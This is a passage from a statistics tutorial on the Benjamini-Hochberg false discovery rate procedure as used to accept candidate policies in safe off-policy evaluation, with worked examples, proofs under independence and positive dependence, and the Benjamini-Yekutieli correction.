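Suppose the advertiser has ten candidates and sets δ to 0.05. The thresholds then rise in steps of 0.05/10 = 0.005.

| Rank k | p-value | Threshold | Meets its threshold? | BH decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | accept |
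| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | accept |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | accept |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | accept |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | accept |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | fail |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | no | fail |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | no | fail |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | no | fail |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.050 | no | fail |

The quickest way to find k is to start at rank 10 and work backwards. The p-values at ranks 10 to 6 all exceed their thresholds. The first p-value within its threshold is at rank 5, so k is 5 and BH accepts the five candidates at ranks 1 to 5, regardless of the comparisons at ranks 1 to 4.

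### Why BH accepts the third candidate

BH accepts the third candidate even though its p-value of 0.016 is above the threshold of 0.015 at its rank. That threshold would be the cutoff for the whole batch if BH accepted only three candidates. It accepts five, so the cutoff for every candidate is 0.025, well above 0.016. Excluding the third candidate would also mean accepting two others with weaker evidence.

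Benjamini and Hochberg give another way to understand this. Suppose the user accepts every candidate with a p-value at or below a cutoff t. There are at most r unsafe candidates, and each has a p-value that low with probability at most t, so the expected number of false acceptances is at most rt. Dividing rt by the number of candidates accepted gives a cautious estimate of the share of accepted candidates that are unsafe. BH sets t to accept as many candidates as possible while keeping this estimate at or below δ.

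With a cutoff of 0.016, the estimate is 0.16/3, or 5.3%, which is slightly too high. Raising the cutoff to 0.018 adds only 0.02 to the expected number of false acceptances but accepts a fourth policy, so the estimate falls to 0.18/4, or 4.5%. It is 0.24/5, or 4.8%, at 0.024 and 6.8% at 0.041, and it keeps rising from there. The third candidate is therefore acceptable because the fourth and fifth also have low p-values. Ten unsafe candidates would produce, on average, at most 0.25 p-values of 0.025 or lower, and this batch has five.

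Many programs report the result as adjusted p-values. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines an adjusted p-value as the smallest level at which the procedure would accept the candidate. For BH, the user multiplies each p(k) by r/k, then replaces each result with the smallest result at that rank or any later rank. In the example this gives 0.010, 0.020, 0.045, 0.045, 0.048, 0.068, 0.086, 0.26, 0.53 and 0.83. The third value was 0.053 before the replacement. Accepting every candidate with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05 gives the same five policies. The standard R function p.adjust() does this calculation.

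### Bonferroni, Holm and no correction

On the same ten p-values, the other common choices give these results:

| Method | Policies accepted | What the method keeps at or below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | each unsafe candidate's chance of passing |
| BH | 5 | the FDR |
| Holm | 2 | the FWER |
| Bonferroni | 2 | the FWER |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.005. Holm's method starts the same way, but each time it accepts candidates, it divides δ by the number that remain and tests those again. It accepts two candidates at 0.005 and then compares the other eight with 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The smallest remaining p-value is 0.016, so Holm's method stops.

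Holm's looser cutoffs keep Bonferroni's guarantee that the probability of accepting any unsafe policy is at most δ, however the tests depend on each other. With r0 unsafe candidates, the chance that any of them has a p-value at or below δ/r0 is at most r0 × δ/r0 = δ. Suppose none does. Until Holm accepts an unsafe policy, all r0 of them remain, so it divides δ by at least r0 and its cutoff is at most δ/r0. Every unsafe candidate's p-value is above that cutoff, so Holm never accepts one. Holm accepts everything Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, but Bonferroni is still useful for reporting because its lower bounds at confidence 1 − δ/r hold for all r candidates at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

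BH and Holm use the same thresholds at the first and last ranks and differ in between. At rank 5 of 10, the BH threshold is 0.025 and Holm's is 0.0083. At rank 50 of 100, they are 0.025 and 0.00098.

Because of these higher thresholds, BH does not control the FWER. Suppose five of ten candidates are good enough that their p-values are practically zero, the other five are unsafe but only just below ρ−, and the tests are independent. BH always accepts the five good policies, so it also accepts any unsafe one with a p-value of at most 6 × 0.005 = 0.03. The chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy is about 14%. Holm would compare the last five p-values with 0.01, which keeps this chance at 4.9%. The FDR under BH is still only 2.5%, because when BH accepts an unsafe policy, it is usually one of six accepted.

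BH gains more over Bonferroni when more of the candidates are safe. In the earlier batch of 100 candidates, 90 are just below ρ− and 10 are safe, and each safe one would pass a single 5% test 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, BH accepts about three of the safe policies on average and Bonferroni about two. In the batch with 50 of each kind, BH accepts about 32 safe policies and Bonferroni about 11. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.0005 in both batches, while BH's is typically about 0.002 in the first and 0.016 in the second.

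Benjamini and Hochberg found a similar pattern in simulations. With 32 independent tests, all of real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and BH detected 65%. With four tests, two of them of real effects, Bonferroni detected 62% and BH detected 70%. They also reanalyzed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments, covering cardiac and other events after treatment began. Bonferroni supported three of the reported differences. BH also supported a fourth, a reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below the threshold of 0.0133. In Hemerik's example, which uses 279 p-values from property sales data, Holm rejects 36 null hypotheses and BH rejects 58.

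The Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) correction, a stricter version of BH, is valid under any dependence between the tests and accepts only one of the ten candidates.

### BH with lower bounds

Safety tests often report lower confidence bounds instead of p-values, and a user can run BH directly on the bounds. The user finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have lower bounds of at least ρ− at confidence 1 − kδ/r, then accepts all of those candidates.

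The two versions agree because a candidate's p-value is at most t exactly when its bound L(t) reaches ρ−. The k-th smallest p-value is at most kδ/r exactly when at least k candidates have p-values that low, which means that at least k bounds at confidence 1 − kδ/r reach ρ−. In the example, the count goes as follows:

| k | Confidence of the bounds | Bounds that reach ρ− | At least k? |
|---|---|---|---|
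| 10 | 95% | 6 | no |
| 9 | 95.5% | 6 | no |
| 8 | 96% | 5 | no |
| 7 | 96.5% | 5 | no |
| 6 | 97% | 5 | no |
| 5 | 97.5% | 5 | yes |

So k is 5, and BH accepts the five candidates whose 97.5% lower bounds reach ρ−.

The user can skip some of these rows. Six bounds reach ρ− at 95%, and raising the confidence can only lower the bounds, so k cannot be more than 6. The user therefore computes the bounds for k = 6 next, at 97%. Only five reach ρ− there, so the user moves to k = 5. Five pass again, and the search ends after three sets of bounds.

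The third candidate's result is easier to understand in terms of lower confidence bounds. Suppose ρ− is 0.080 and every estimate has a standard error of 0.005, as in the advertiser's earlier test. A p-value of 0.016 then corresponds to an estimated return of about 0.0907. The candidate's 98.5% lower bound is 0.0799, just below ρ−, and its 97.5% lower bound is 0.0809, which is above ρ−. The user would need 98.5% confidence in each policy if only three were going to pass, but 97.5% is enough if five pass.

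This version works only if a candidate's bound never rises as the confidence level rises, so the truncation threshold c must again stay fixed. With the bootstrap, the user should compute the bounds at every level from the same resamples. The 97.5% level also matters for reporting, because *Discovering the false discovery rate* (Benjamini, 2010) describes a procedure that uses the same level, 1 − kδ/r, for confidence intervals on k selected results.

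### The proof for independent tests

The estimate rt divided by the number of acceptances explains why BH is reasonable, but it does not prove that the FDR stays below δ, because BH chooses its cutoff after seeing the p-values and this could make the estimate too optimistic. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the bound by induction on the number of tests. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a shorter proof that considers one unsafe candidate at a time.

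The proof assumes that each unsafe candidate's p-value is independent of all the others, which holds if, for example, the user tests every candidate on its own set of trajectories. The proof also assumes at first that these p-values are uniform, meaning that each is at most t with probability exactly t. In practice, this describes policies whose returns are almost equal to ρ−.

**Split the FDP among the unsafe candidates.** If BH accepts A policies, each false acceptance adds 1/A to the false discovery proportion. Taking expected values and separating the cases A = 1, A = 2 and so on gives

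FDR = sum over unsafe candidates i, and over k = 1, …, r, of (1/k) × P(BH accepts i and A = k).

**Write acceptance in terms of the p-value.** When BH accepts exactly k policies, they are the ones with p-values at or below kδ/r. With pᵢ for candidate i's p-value, the probability in the sum is therefore

P(pᵢ ≤ kδ/r and A = k).

If A, the number of acceptances, did not depend on pᵢ, this would be the product of two separate probabilities. But a low pᵢ can raise A.

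**Replace the p-value with zero.** Let Aᵢ be the number of policies BH would accept if candidate i had a p-value of zero and the others kept theirs. Whenever pᵢ is at or below kδ/r, A equals k exactly when Aᵢ equals k. To see why, recall that BH looks for the largest k such that at least k p-values fall at or below kδ/r. Candidate i already counts towards the total at rank k and at every higher rank, so lowering its p-value to zero changes nothing there. It can change the totals only at lower ranks, which do not matter if BH stops at k. The probability therefore becomes

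P(pᵢ ≤ kδ/r and Aᵢ = k).

In the ten-candidate example, each candidate's cutoff depends only on the other nine p-values. We find it by setting the candidate's own p-value to zero, running the procedure, and multiplying the number of acceptances by 0.005. For the third candidate, there are still five acceptances, so the cutoff is 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 and its actual p-value of 0.016 passes. For the sixth, there are six acceptances, so the cutoff is 0.030 and its actual p-value of 0.041 fails.

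**Use independence.** Since Aᵢ depends only on the other candidates' p-values, it is independent of pᵢ, and the probability splits into

P(pᵢ ≤ kδ/r) × P(Aᵢ = k).

This is the only step that uses independence, and candidates tested on the same trajectories generally do not satisfy it.

**Cancel k.** For a uniform p-value, the first factor is kδ/r. Multiplying by 1/k leaves

(δ/r) × P(Aᵢ = k).

BH sets its cutoff in proportion to k, the number of policies accepted. A cutoff k times as high makes an unsafe candidate k times as likely to pass, but that candidate is then only 1/k of the accepted policies, so the two effects on the false discovery rate cancel.

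**Add up.** A p-value of zero always passes, so Aᵢ is at least 1, and it is at most r. The probabilities P(Aᵢ = k) therefore add up to 1, and each unsafe candidate contributes exactly δ/r to the FDR. With r0 unsafe candidates,

FDR = δ × r0/r.

If six of ten candidates are unsafe, the FDR at δ = 0.05 is 3%. If all ten are unsafe, the FDR is 5%, and so is the chance that BH accepts any candidate.

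The result does not depend on how good the safe policies are, which Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) call the surprising part in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*. Excellent safe policies raise the cutoff and let in more unsafe policies, but they also raise the total number of acceptances in the same proportion. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that the FDR would depend on the quality of the safe policies if the thresholds rose faster or slower than in proportion to k.

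Most unsafe policies are not right at the bound, and those well below it get low p-values less often than those at it. P(pᵢ ≤ kδ/r) is then smaller than kδ/r, so the final equality in the proof becomes "at most". If an unsafe candidate's return is one standard error below ρ−, its p-value is at or below 0.05 with probability 0.4% and at or below 0.005 with probability about 0.02%. With six such candidates among ten, the FDR is at most about 0.25%, compared with 3% for six candidates right at the bound. Conservative p-values, such as those from the truncated inequality, also lower the FDR.

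If the user knew r0, they could use up this slack by running BH at δr/r0, which would still keep the FDR at or below δ. A common way to estimate r0 is to count the p-values above some value c and divide by 1 − c, since unsafe candidates produce most of the large p-values. In the example, only one p-value exceeds 0.5, so the estimate is 2. BH would then run at a level of 0.25 and accept seven policies, one more than a user who makes no correction. Benjamini warns that using an estimate of r0 removes the guarantee unless the method includes further adjustments, and that these adjustments matter most under dependence or when nearly every null hypothesis is true. A batch of small variations on the current policy can meet both conditions.

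### Mistakes in running the procedure

A common error is to start from the smallest p-value and stop at the first missed threshold. In the example, this means stopping at rank 3 and accepting two policies instead of five. This is a step-down procedure, whereas BH is a step-up procedure. The names refer to test statistics, which are large when p-values are small. With the same thresholds, a step-up procedure never accepts fewer candidates than a step-down one, as *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests* (2017) notes.

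Stopping early misses good policies, but the guarantee still holds for independent tests. If the step-down version accepts k policies, including candidate i, then it still accepts k policies when pᵢ is set to zero. The reverse can fail, because setting pᵢ to zero may let the procedure continue past a rank where it would otherwise have stopped. The replacement step in the proof therefore gives an upper bound instead of an equality, and the FDR is still at most δr0/r.

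A step-down procedure can also use higher thresholds. Gavrilov, Benjamini and Sarkar (2009), in *An adaptive step-down procedure with proven FDR control under independence*, use kδ/(r + 1 − k(1 − δ)) at rank k. In the example, these thresholds start at 0.00498, 0.0110 and 0.0184, and the procedure accepts seven policies. One of the seven has a p-value of 0.060, so it would have failed a 5% test on its own. BH never accepts a policy with a p-value above δ, which is a good reason to prefer it when each accepted policy may go into use.

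Leaving failed candidates out of r breaks the guarantee. Suppose the user drops the four candidates with p-values above 0.05, because they have no chance of passing, and runs BH on the other six. The threshold at rank 6 is now 0.05, so BH accepts all six. Whenever every remaining p-value is at most δ, the largest one meets the last threshold, and BH gives the same result as no correction. In the batch with 90 candidates just below the bound and 10 safe ones, dropping the failed candidates gives an FDR of about 35%. Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the hypotheses are known in advance, so r must count every candidate tested, even those that failed badly or that a colleague tested and discarded.

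Padding the list causes the opposite problem. If the user adds 20 policies that are certain to pass, r becomes 30, and the original sixth candidate moves to rank 26, where the threshold is 0.043. Its p-value of 0.041 now passes. The FDR guarantee still holds for the 26 accepted policies as a group, but not for the six the user cares about.

Screening candidates on the test data amounts to leaving failures out of r. Suppose the user has 100 candidates, keeps the ten with the smallest p-values and runs BH on them with r = 10 at a level of 5%. The threshold at rank k is k × 0.05/10, which equals k × 0.50/100, so the user has in effect run BH on all 100 candidates at a level of 50%, stopping at rank 10. If all 100 are just below ρ− and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is almost 50%, and every acceptance is false. Choosing the ten by their estimated returns on the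 test data, or from a plot of those returns, has much the same effect.

Screening on the training data carries no statistical penalty, just as in the search for a single candidate, and r counts only the candidates that go on to the test. If the advertiser had also tested ten candidates with no chance of passing, r would have been 20, the thresholds would have risen in steps of 0.0025, and BH would have accepted two policies instead of five. A user with a hundred proposals should therefore, before using the test set, use the training set to remove those that are unlikely to pass. The only risk is that the screen discards some safe policies.

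The user must also choose δ before seeing the results. A user who has seen the adjusted p-values could raise the level to 7% to accept a sixth policy, or report 4.8%, which still accepts five and sounds stricter than 5%. Suppose a user tries 1%, moves to 5% if nothing passes, and then to 10% if still nothing does. If all the candidates are just below the bound and the tests are independent, this user accepts something 10% of the time, whichever level appears in the report. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) describes the same problem for a single test, where someone prepared to reject at level p for every p up to 0.10 has a true error rate of 0.10, not p.

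The reported level can be even more misleading. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) considers a researcher who claims significance at 1% whenever p is at most 0.01, and at 5% otherwise. Whenever this researcher uses the 1% level, the test rejects, even if the null hypothesis is true. A user can still look at the adjusted p-values to see how the accepted set changes with the level, as long as the decision follows the δ set beforehand. Some procedures based on e-values let the user choose the level afterwards, as *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) shows, but BH with ordinary p-values does not.

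## Candidates tested on the same trajectories

The proof for independent tests does not cover candidates tested on the same trajectories, because their p-values depend on each other. If a log happens to contain unusually many clicks, the estimated returns of all the candidates tend to rise. If users who saw offer A happened to click more than usual, candidates that favour A look better and candidates that favour B may look worse. Giving each candidate its own trajectories would restore independence but leave far less data for each test.

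Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH still controls the false discovery rate when the tests are positively dependent in a particular sense, and that a stricter version does so under any dependence.

### Positive regression dependence

Their condition is positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), here the unsafe candidates. Roughly, a low p-value for an unsafe candidate must not make high p-values more likely among the other candidates.

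The exact definition uses increasing sets. A set D of possible lists of p-values is increasing if raising any p-value in a list that belongs to D always gives another list in D. For example, the lists for which BH accepts at most three policies form an increasing set, because raising p-values never leads BH to accept more. The p-values are PRDS if, for every unsafe candidate i and every increasing set D,

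P((p₁, …, p_r) ∈ D | pᵢ ≤ x) never decreases as x rises.

In the example, BH must be at least as likely to select at most three policies given pᵢ ≤ 0.05 as given pᵢ ≤ 0.005.

Wang's note uses this version. Benjamini and Yekutieli originally conditioned on pᵢ = x, which is stronger. *Large-scale and high-dimensional statistical inference* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves that the original version implies the newer one. The probability given pᵢ ≤ x is an average of the probabilities given each exact value up to x. If those probabilities rise with the value, their average rises with x, because raising x adds larger terms.

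PRDS places no condition on how the safe candidates' p-values depend on each other. It still holds after any increasing transformation of the individual p-values, and a user can check it on the test statistics because each p-value is a decreasing function of its statistic.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's theorem is that BH at level δ has

FDR ≤ δ × r0/r

whenever the p-values are PRDS. This matches the result for independent tests, except that the FDR can now be lower than δ × r0/r even if every unsafe policy is right at the bound.

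### The proof under PRDS

Wang gives a short proof, which he credits to Finner, Dickhaus and Roters. It starts from the same formula as the proof for independent tests:

FDR = sum over unsafe candidates i, and over k = 1, …, r, of (1/k) × P(pᵢ ≤ kδ/r and A = k).

The probability in this sum equals P(pᵢ ≤ kδ/r) × P(A = k | pᵢ ≤ kδ/r). The first factor is at most kδ/r because the p-value is valid, so k cancels as before. Candidate i therefore contributes at most

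(δ/r) × [sum over k of P(A = k | pᵢ ≤ kδ/r)].

We still have to show that the sum in brackets is at most 1. This would be immediate if every term had the same condition, since A takes only one value. But the condition changes with k, and in general the terms can add up to more than 1.

To compare them, let

b_k = P(A ≥ k | pᵢ ≤ kδ/r),

and set b_(r+1) to zero. The event A = k is the event A ≥ k without the event A ≥ k + 1, so

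P(A = k | pᵢ ≤ kδ/r) = b_k − P(A ≥ k + 1 | pᵢ ≤ kδ/r).

This is where the proof uses PRDS. The lists with A ≤ k form an increasing set, so the probability of A ≤ k cannot fall when the condition on pᵢ loosens, and the probability of A ≥ k + 1 cannot rise. Loosening the condition from kδ/r to (k + 1)δ/r turns the last term into b_(k+1), so that term is at least b_(k+1). Hence

P(A = k | pᵢ ≤ kδ/r) ≤ b_k − b_(k+1).

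When we add these differences from k = 1 to r, everything cancels except b₁ − b_(r+1), which equals b₁. A p-value at or below δ/r always passes, so b₁ is 1. Each unsafe candidate contributes at most δ/r, so r0 of them together contribute at most δ × r0/r.

### Normal statistics and a shared control

An average of many importance-weighted returns is roughly normal, so suppose the test statistics X₁, …, X_r are jointly normal and a high value counts as evidence of safety. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that the statistics are PRDS if each unsafe candidate's statistic Xᵢ has zero or positive covariance with every other statistic. When Xᵢ is one unit higher, the expected value of each other statistic changes by its covariance with Xᵢ divided by the variance of Xᵢ, and the spread around those expected values stays the same. So if no covariance is negative, a higher Xᵢ doesn't make low values of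 the other statistics more likely.

The lecture notes also prove the converse, that a single negative covariance involving an unsafe candidate breaks PRDS. Two safe candidates can have a negative covariance without breaking PRDS, but a user who doesn't know which candidates are safe has to check every pair.

A t-test divides each estimate by an estimated standard deviation. Benjamini and Yekutieli cover the case in which all the tests share one estimate S, independent of the normal numerators, with S² following a scaled chi-square distribution. The ratios are not PRDS, because a larger S moves positive statistics down towards zero and negative ones up. BH still controls the FDR for one-sided tests if δ is below 1/2 and no unsafe candidate's numerator has a negative covariance with another numerator. This holds because BH accepts only candidates with p-values at or below δ, which come from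 positive statistics, and a change in S moves all positive statistics in the same direction.

This result covers experiments that compare several treatments with one control group. Each treatment has its own independent group, and the group averages are normal with variances known up to a common factor, which S² estimates. If the control group does badly by chance, every treatment looks better, so the statistics are positively correlated. BH is therefore valid for one-sided tests at any level below 1/2. In Benjamini and Yekutieli's example, researchers compared uterine weights in six groups of mice with those in a control group. The p-values were 0.002, 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.101 and 0.183. BH at 5% finds four differences, while a resampling method that controls the FWER finds three.

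For policies, the equivalent is a live experiment in which the behaviour policy serves one group of users and each candidate serves its own. In tests on logs, each candidate instead has its own standard deviation, computed from the same weighted returns as its average. With thousands of trajectories and moderate weights, these standard deviations hardly vary, and the simpler normal result is a good approximation. With a few very large weights, they vary a lot and tend to rise with the averages, and neither result applies exactly.

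### Whether policies meet the condition

Two candidates' importance-weighted returns can have positive or negative covariance. In the following illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, each trajectory has one step. The behaviour policy shows offer A or offer B with probability 0.5 each, and the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever offer the user sees. One candidate always shows A and the other always shows B.

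| Logged offer and reward | Probability | Weighted return of "always A" | Weighted return of "always B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| B, reward 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| either, reward 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each weighted return has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 × 4 − 0.5² = 0.75. The product of the two returns is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 0.5² = −0.25 and their correlation is −0.25/0.75 = −1/3. Averages over any number of independent trajectories have the same correlation. The correlation is negative because every click gives one candidate a positive weighted return and the other zero, so the two policies don't satisfy PRDS.

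Candidates are often less extreme than this. Thomas and colleagues, for instance, mix each candidate with the initial policy to limit overfitting. Suppose each candidate follows the behaviour policy with probability s and otherwise shows its favourite offer. Its weight is then 2 − s for the favourite and s for the other offer. With p for the probability of a reward and m = s(2 − s), the correlation is

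(m − p) / (2 − m − p).

| Probability of a reward | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (an advertiser) | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.98 (a hospital) | −0.96 | −0.92 | 0.33 |

At p = 0.5, the correlation becomes positive when the mixing s exceeds 0.29. For an advertiser whose users rarely click, the threshold is only 0.04, because chance variation in the total number of clicks affects both candidates alike. For a hospital whose patients nearly always recover, it is 0.86, because almost every return is 1. The weighted return then nearly always equals the weight, and a logged action that raises one candidate's weight lowers the other's.

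Testing each candidate's difference from the behaviour policy can make the correlation between candidates negative. The difference for each trajectory is D = R × (w − 1), and in this example w − 1 is 1 − s for one candidate and −(1 − s) for the other. The two differences are therefore opposites, with a correlation of −1 for any p and any s below 1. Subtracting the behaviour policy's return reduces variance by removing what the candidates have in common, which was the source of the positive correlation. The theorem on comparisons with a control doesn't help here because the control and the candidates use the same trajectories. Candidates that depart from the behaviour policy in the same direction still have positively correlated differences.

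Longer trajectories make the sign of the correlation hard to guess. For the two candidates with s = 0.9, if the return of a whole trajectory is 0 or 1 with equal chance regardless of the actions, the correlation is 0.96 over one step, 0.44 over 20 steps and −0.06 over 100 steps. It falls because small differences in the action probabilities multiply into very different weights. In practice, the user has to estimate the correlations from the log.

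### The worst case and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

Without any assumption about dependence, BH at level δ satisfies

FDR ≤ δ × (r0/r) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r).

The sum in parentheses is 2.93 for ten candidates and 5.19 for a hundred. If every candidate is unsafe and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.146 for ten and 0.26 for a hundred.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's proof divides the range from 0 to δ into r bands of width δ/r. Suppose an unsafe candidate's p-value is in the j-th band, between (j − 1)δ/r and jδ/r, and BH accepts it. BH must then have accepted at least j policies, so this candidate adds at most 1/j to the false discovery proportion. A uniform p-value falls in each band with probability δ/r, so the candidate's expected contribution is at most (δ/r) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r). Summing this over the r0 unsafe candidates gives the bound.

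MIT's lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015) point out a gap in this argument. A valid p-value that takes only a few distinct values can fall in a particular band with probability greater than δ/r. Wang's proof avoids the problem because it uses only the probability that pᵢ is at or below each threshold, which validity bounds directly.

The bound is attainable. Suppose there are two candidates, both unsafe, and δ is 0.05. With probability 5%, one of them, chosen at random, has a p-value below 0.025 and the other has a p-value above 0.05. With probability 2.5%, both p-values are between 0.025 and 0.05. Otherwise, both are above 0.05. Each candidate then has a p-value below 0.025 with probability 2.5% and between 0.025 and 0.05 with probability 2.5%, as a valid test allows. BH accepts one candidate in the first case and both in the second, so the chance of a false acceptance is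 7.5%, which equals 5% × (1 + 1/2).

This violates PRDS because BH accepts both policies half the time when the first candidate's p-value is at most 0.05, but never when it is at most 0.025. With ten candidates, the same construction puts k p-values in the k-th band with probability 0.05/k, for each k from 1 to 10, and these probabilities add up to 14.6%.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) correction runs BH at level δ divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r. The factor in the worst-case bound then cancels, and the FDR is at most δ × r0/r under any dependence. For ten candidates at δ = 0.05, the corrected level is 0.0171, and the thresholds rise in steps of 0.00171. The advertiser's batch now looks like this:

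| Rank k | p-value | BH threshold | BY threshold | Meets the BY threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | no |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | no |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | no |

The five largest p-values, from 0.041 to 0.83, also exceed their thresholds, which run from 0.0102 to 0.0171. BY therefore accepts one policy, while BH accepts five.

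Holm's method, which is also valid under any dependence, accepts two. With ten candidates, the BY thresholds are higher than Holm's only at ranks 5 and 6, and only by about 2%. BY can still accept more candidates when many p-values are moderately low, because it is a step-up procedure. For instance, if all ten p-values are 0.015, BY accepts all ten candidates and Holm accepts none. But a user with ten candidates and unknown dependence will usually do at least as well with Holm.

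BY becomes more useful as the number of candidates grows. At rank 50 of 100, its threshold is 0.0048, nearly five times Holm's. In the earlier batch with 50 candidates just below the bound and 50 safe ones, BY would accept about 16 of the safe policies if the tests were independent, compared with about 32 for BH and about 11 for Bonferroni. When only ten of the hundred are safe, BY accepts fewer of them than Bonferroni does. The user needs to choose a method before seeing the p-values.

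### How much negative dependence costs

A distribution reaches the worst case only if the number of low p-values exactly matches how low they are. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the known example "quite bizarre" and rare in practice. They consider the correction very often unnecessary, a view Benjamini repeated in 2010. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that practitioners commonly run BH without the correction and give up the theoretical guarantee.

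Negative correlation between normal statistics does much less damage than the worst case. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite earlier work by Hochberg and Rom on two negatively correlated normal statistics, which found an error rate above δ but only very slightly. A short calculation shows why. If two candidates are right at the bound, BH at 5% accepts something with probability

0.05 − P(both p-values ≤ 0.025) + P(both between 0.025 and 0.05).

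For independent tests, the last two terms both equal 0.025², or about 0.0006, and cancel. Negative correlation of any strength reduces both, so they can differ by at most 0.0006 and the total cannot exceed 5.06%.

Results for larger batches came later. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives what it describes as the first bounds for BH under negative dependence. When the negative dependence is of a weak form, the FDR exceeds its target by at most a small explicit factor that doesn't grow with the number of tests. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, give the bound's order as δ × log(1/δ) and note that it concerns negative dependence among the true null hypotheses, which here are the unsafe candidates.

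BH can exceed its target FDR when the test statistics have a mixture of positive and negative correlations. Benjamini had reported strong simulation evidence that BH controls the FDR for two-sided normal tests under any correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found and he checked. In the counterexample, 96% of the null hypotheses are true. Their statistics rise with a shared random factor, while those of the real effects fall with it. At a target level of 1%, the FDR is above 1.04% when there are enough tests. This excess is tiny, which helps explain why it went unnoticed in years of simulations.

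In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) found a larger effect for one-sided tests, the kind used for safety. With enough tests, correlated normal statistics can raise the FDR to at least 8.1% at a level of 5%, and to at least 1.8% at a level of 1%. In Lei's construction, the true nulls are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the real effects. When chance makes the nulls look more significant, it therefore tends to make the real effects look less significant, so false findings increase while true ones decrease.

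A policy search could produce this pattern if it proposed many small variations on one slightly harmful idea, along with a few good policies that do the opposite, and the user tested every candidate's difference from the behaviour policy. The unsafe candidates would be positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the safe ones. Lei's figures are lower bounds on the worst-case FDR over any number of tests, so the FDR for a batch of a hundred tests might not reach them. Nobody has yet shown how high the FDR can go for normal statistics in general, although Lei conjectures that his examples are close to the worst when δ is very small.

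Shang and Guo prove an upper limit on the false discovery rate that doesn't grow with the number of tests and allows correlations of either sign. It has little practical use here because it requires correlations to shrink with the distance between tests in some ordering, as they might along a genome, and candidate policies have no natural ordering. The limit is also loose. In one of their one-sided settings, with 10,000 true nulls and a level of 5%, it is about 16 times the level, compared with 9.8 times for the worst case under any dependence. It drops below the worst case only with far more tests.

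For a hundred candidates or fewer with roughly normal estimates, negative correlation may therefore raise an FDR of 5% by up to a few percentage points, and often by much less. Inaccurate p-values can raise the FDR more. In the earlier example of ten treatment policies with rare failures, it was nearly 20% even though the tests were independent.

A user who can model the dependence can instead use the dependence-adjusted BH procedure from *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, which sets a separate cutoff for each hypothesis. Under positive dependence it always accepts at least as many candidates as BH, and some versions always accept at least as many as BY. Shang and Guo list it among methods that restore exact control when the dependence is known. Someone working from a log would have to estimate the dependence, so the control would be approximate.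 Tests based on e-values don't require this estimate.

### What positive dependence hides

BH controls the average false discovery proportion under positive dependence, but the proportion can vary widely between batches. In the extreme case, all r candidates are copies of one unsafe policy exactly at the bound. Their p-values are identical, so BH accepts all of them if that p-value is at most δ and none otherwise. These p-values are PRDS and the FDR is exactly δ, but with probability δ the user accepts r unsafe policies and no safe ones.

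Dependence also changes the expected number of false acceptances under BH, because BH's cutoff depends on how many candidates have low p-values. Dependence has no effect on this number when a user runs uncorrected tests. At δ = 0.05, BH makes 100 × 0.05 = 5 false acceptances on average with a hundred identical unsafe candidates. For independent unsafe candidates, *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* shows that the average is below 2.05δ for any number of candidates, as long as δ is at most 0.1. That limit is about 0.1 at δ = 0.05, and the average for a hundred independent candidates right at the bound is about 0.055. If each unsafe policy deployed causes the same loss and the user deploys everything that passes, the expected loss is about 90 times larger with the identical candidates, although the FDR is 5% in both cases. The notes advise users to guard against excessive correlation as well as check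 PRDS.

The same thing happens when some candidates are safe. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are so good that they always pass, and the other 50 are exactly at the bound.

| | Unsafe candidates independent | Unsafe candidates identical |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of any false acceptance | 73% | 5% |
| Unsafe share when there is one | usually 2% to 7% | 50% |

With independent candidates, BH accepts at most four unsafe policies in 99% of batches. A user who sees 51 acceptances can expect one or two of them to be unsafe. With identical candidates, the accepted set contains no unsafe policies in 95% of batches, but half of it is unsafe in the rest. Shang and Guo cite several studies suggesting that moderate dependence mainly affects the variability of the false discovery proportion rather than its average.

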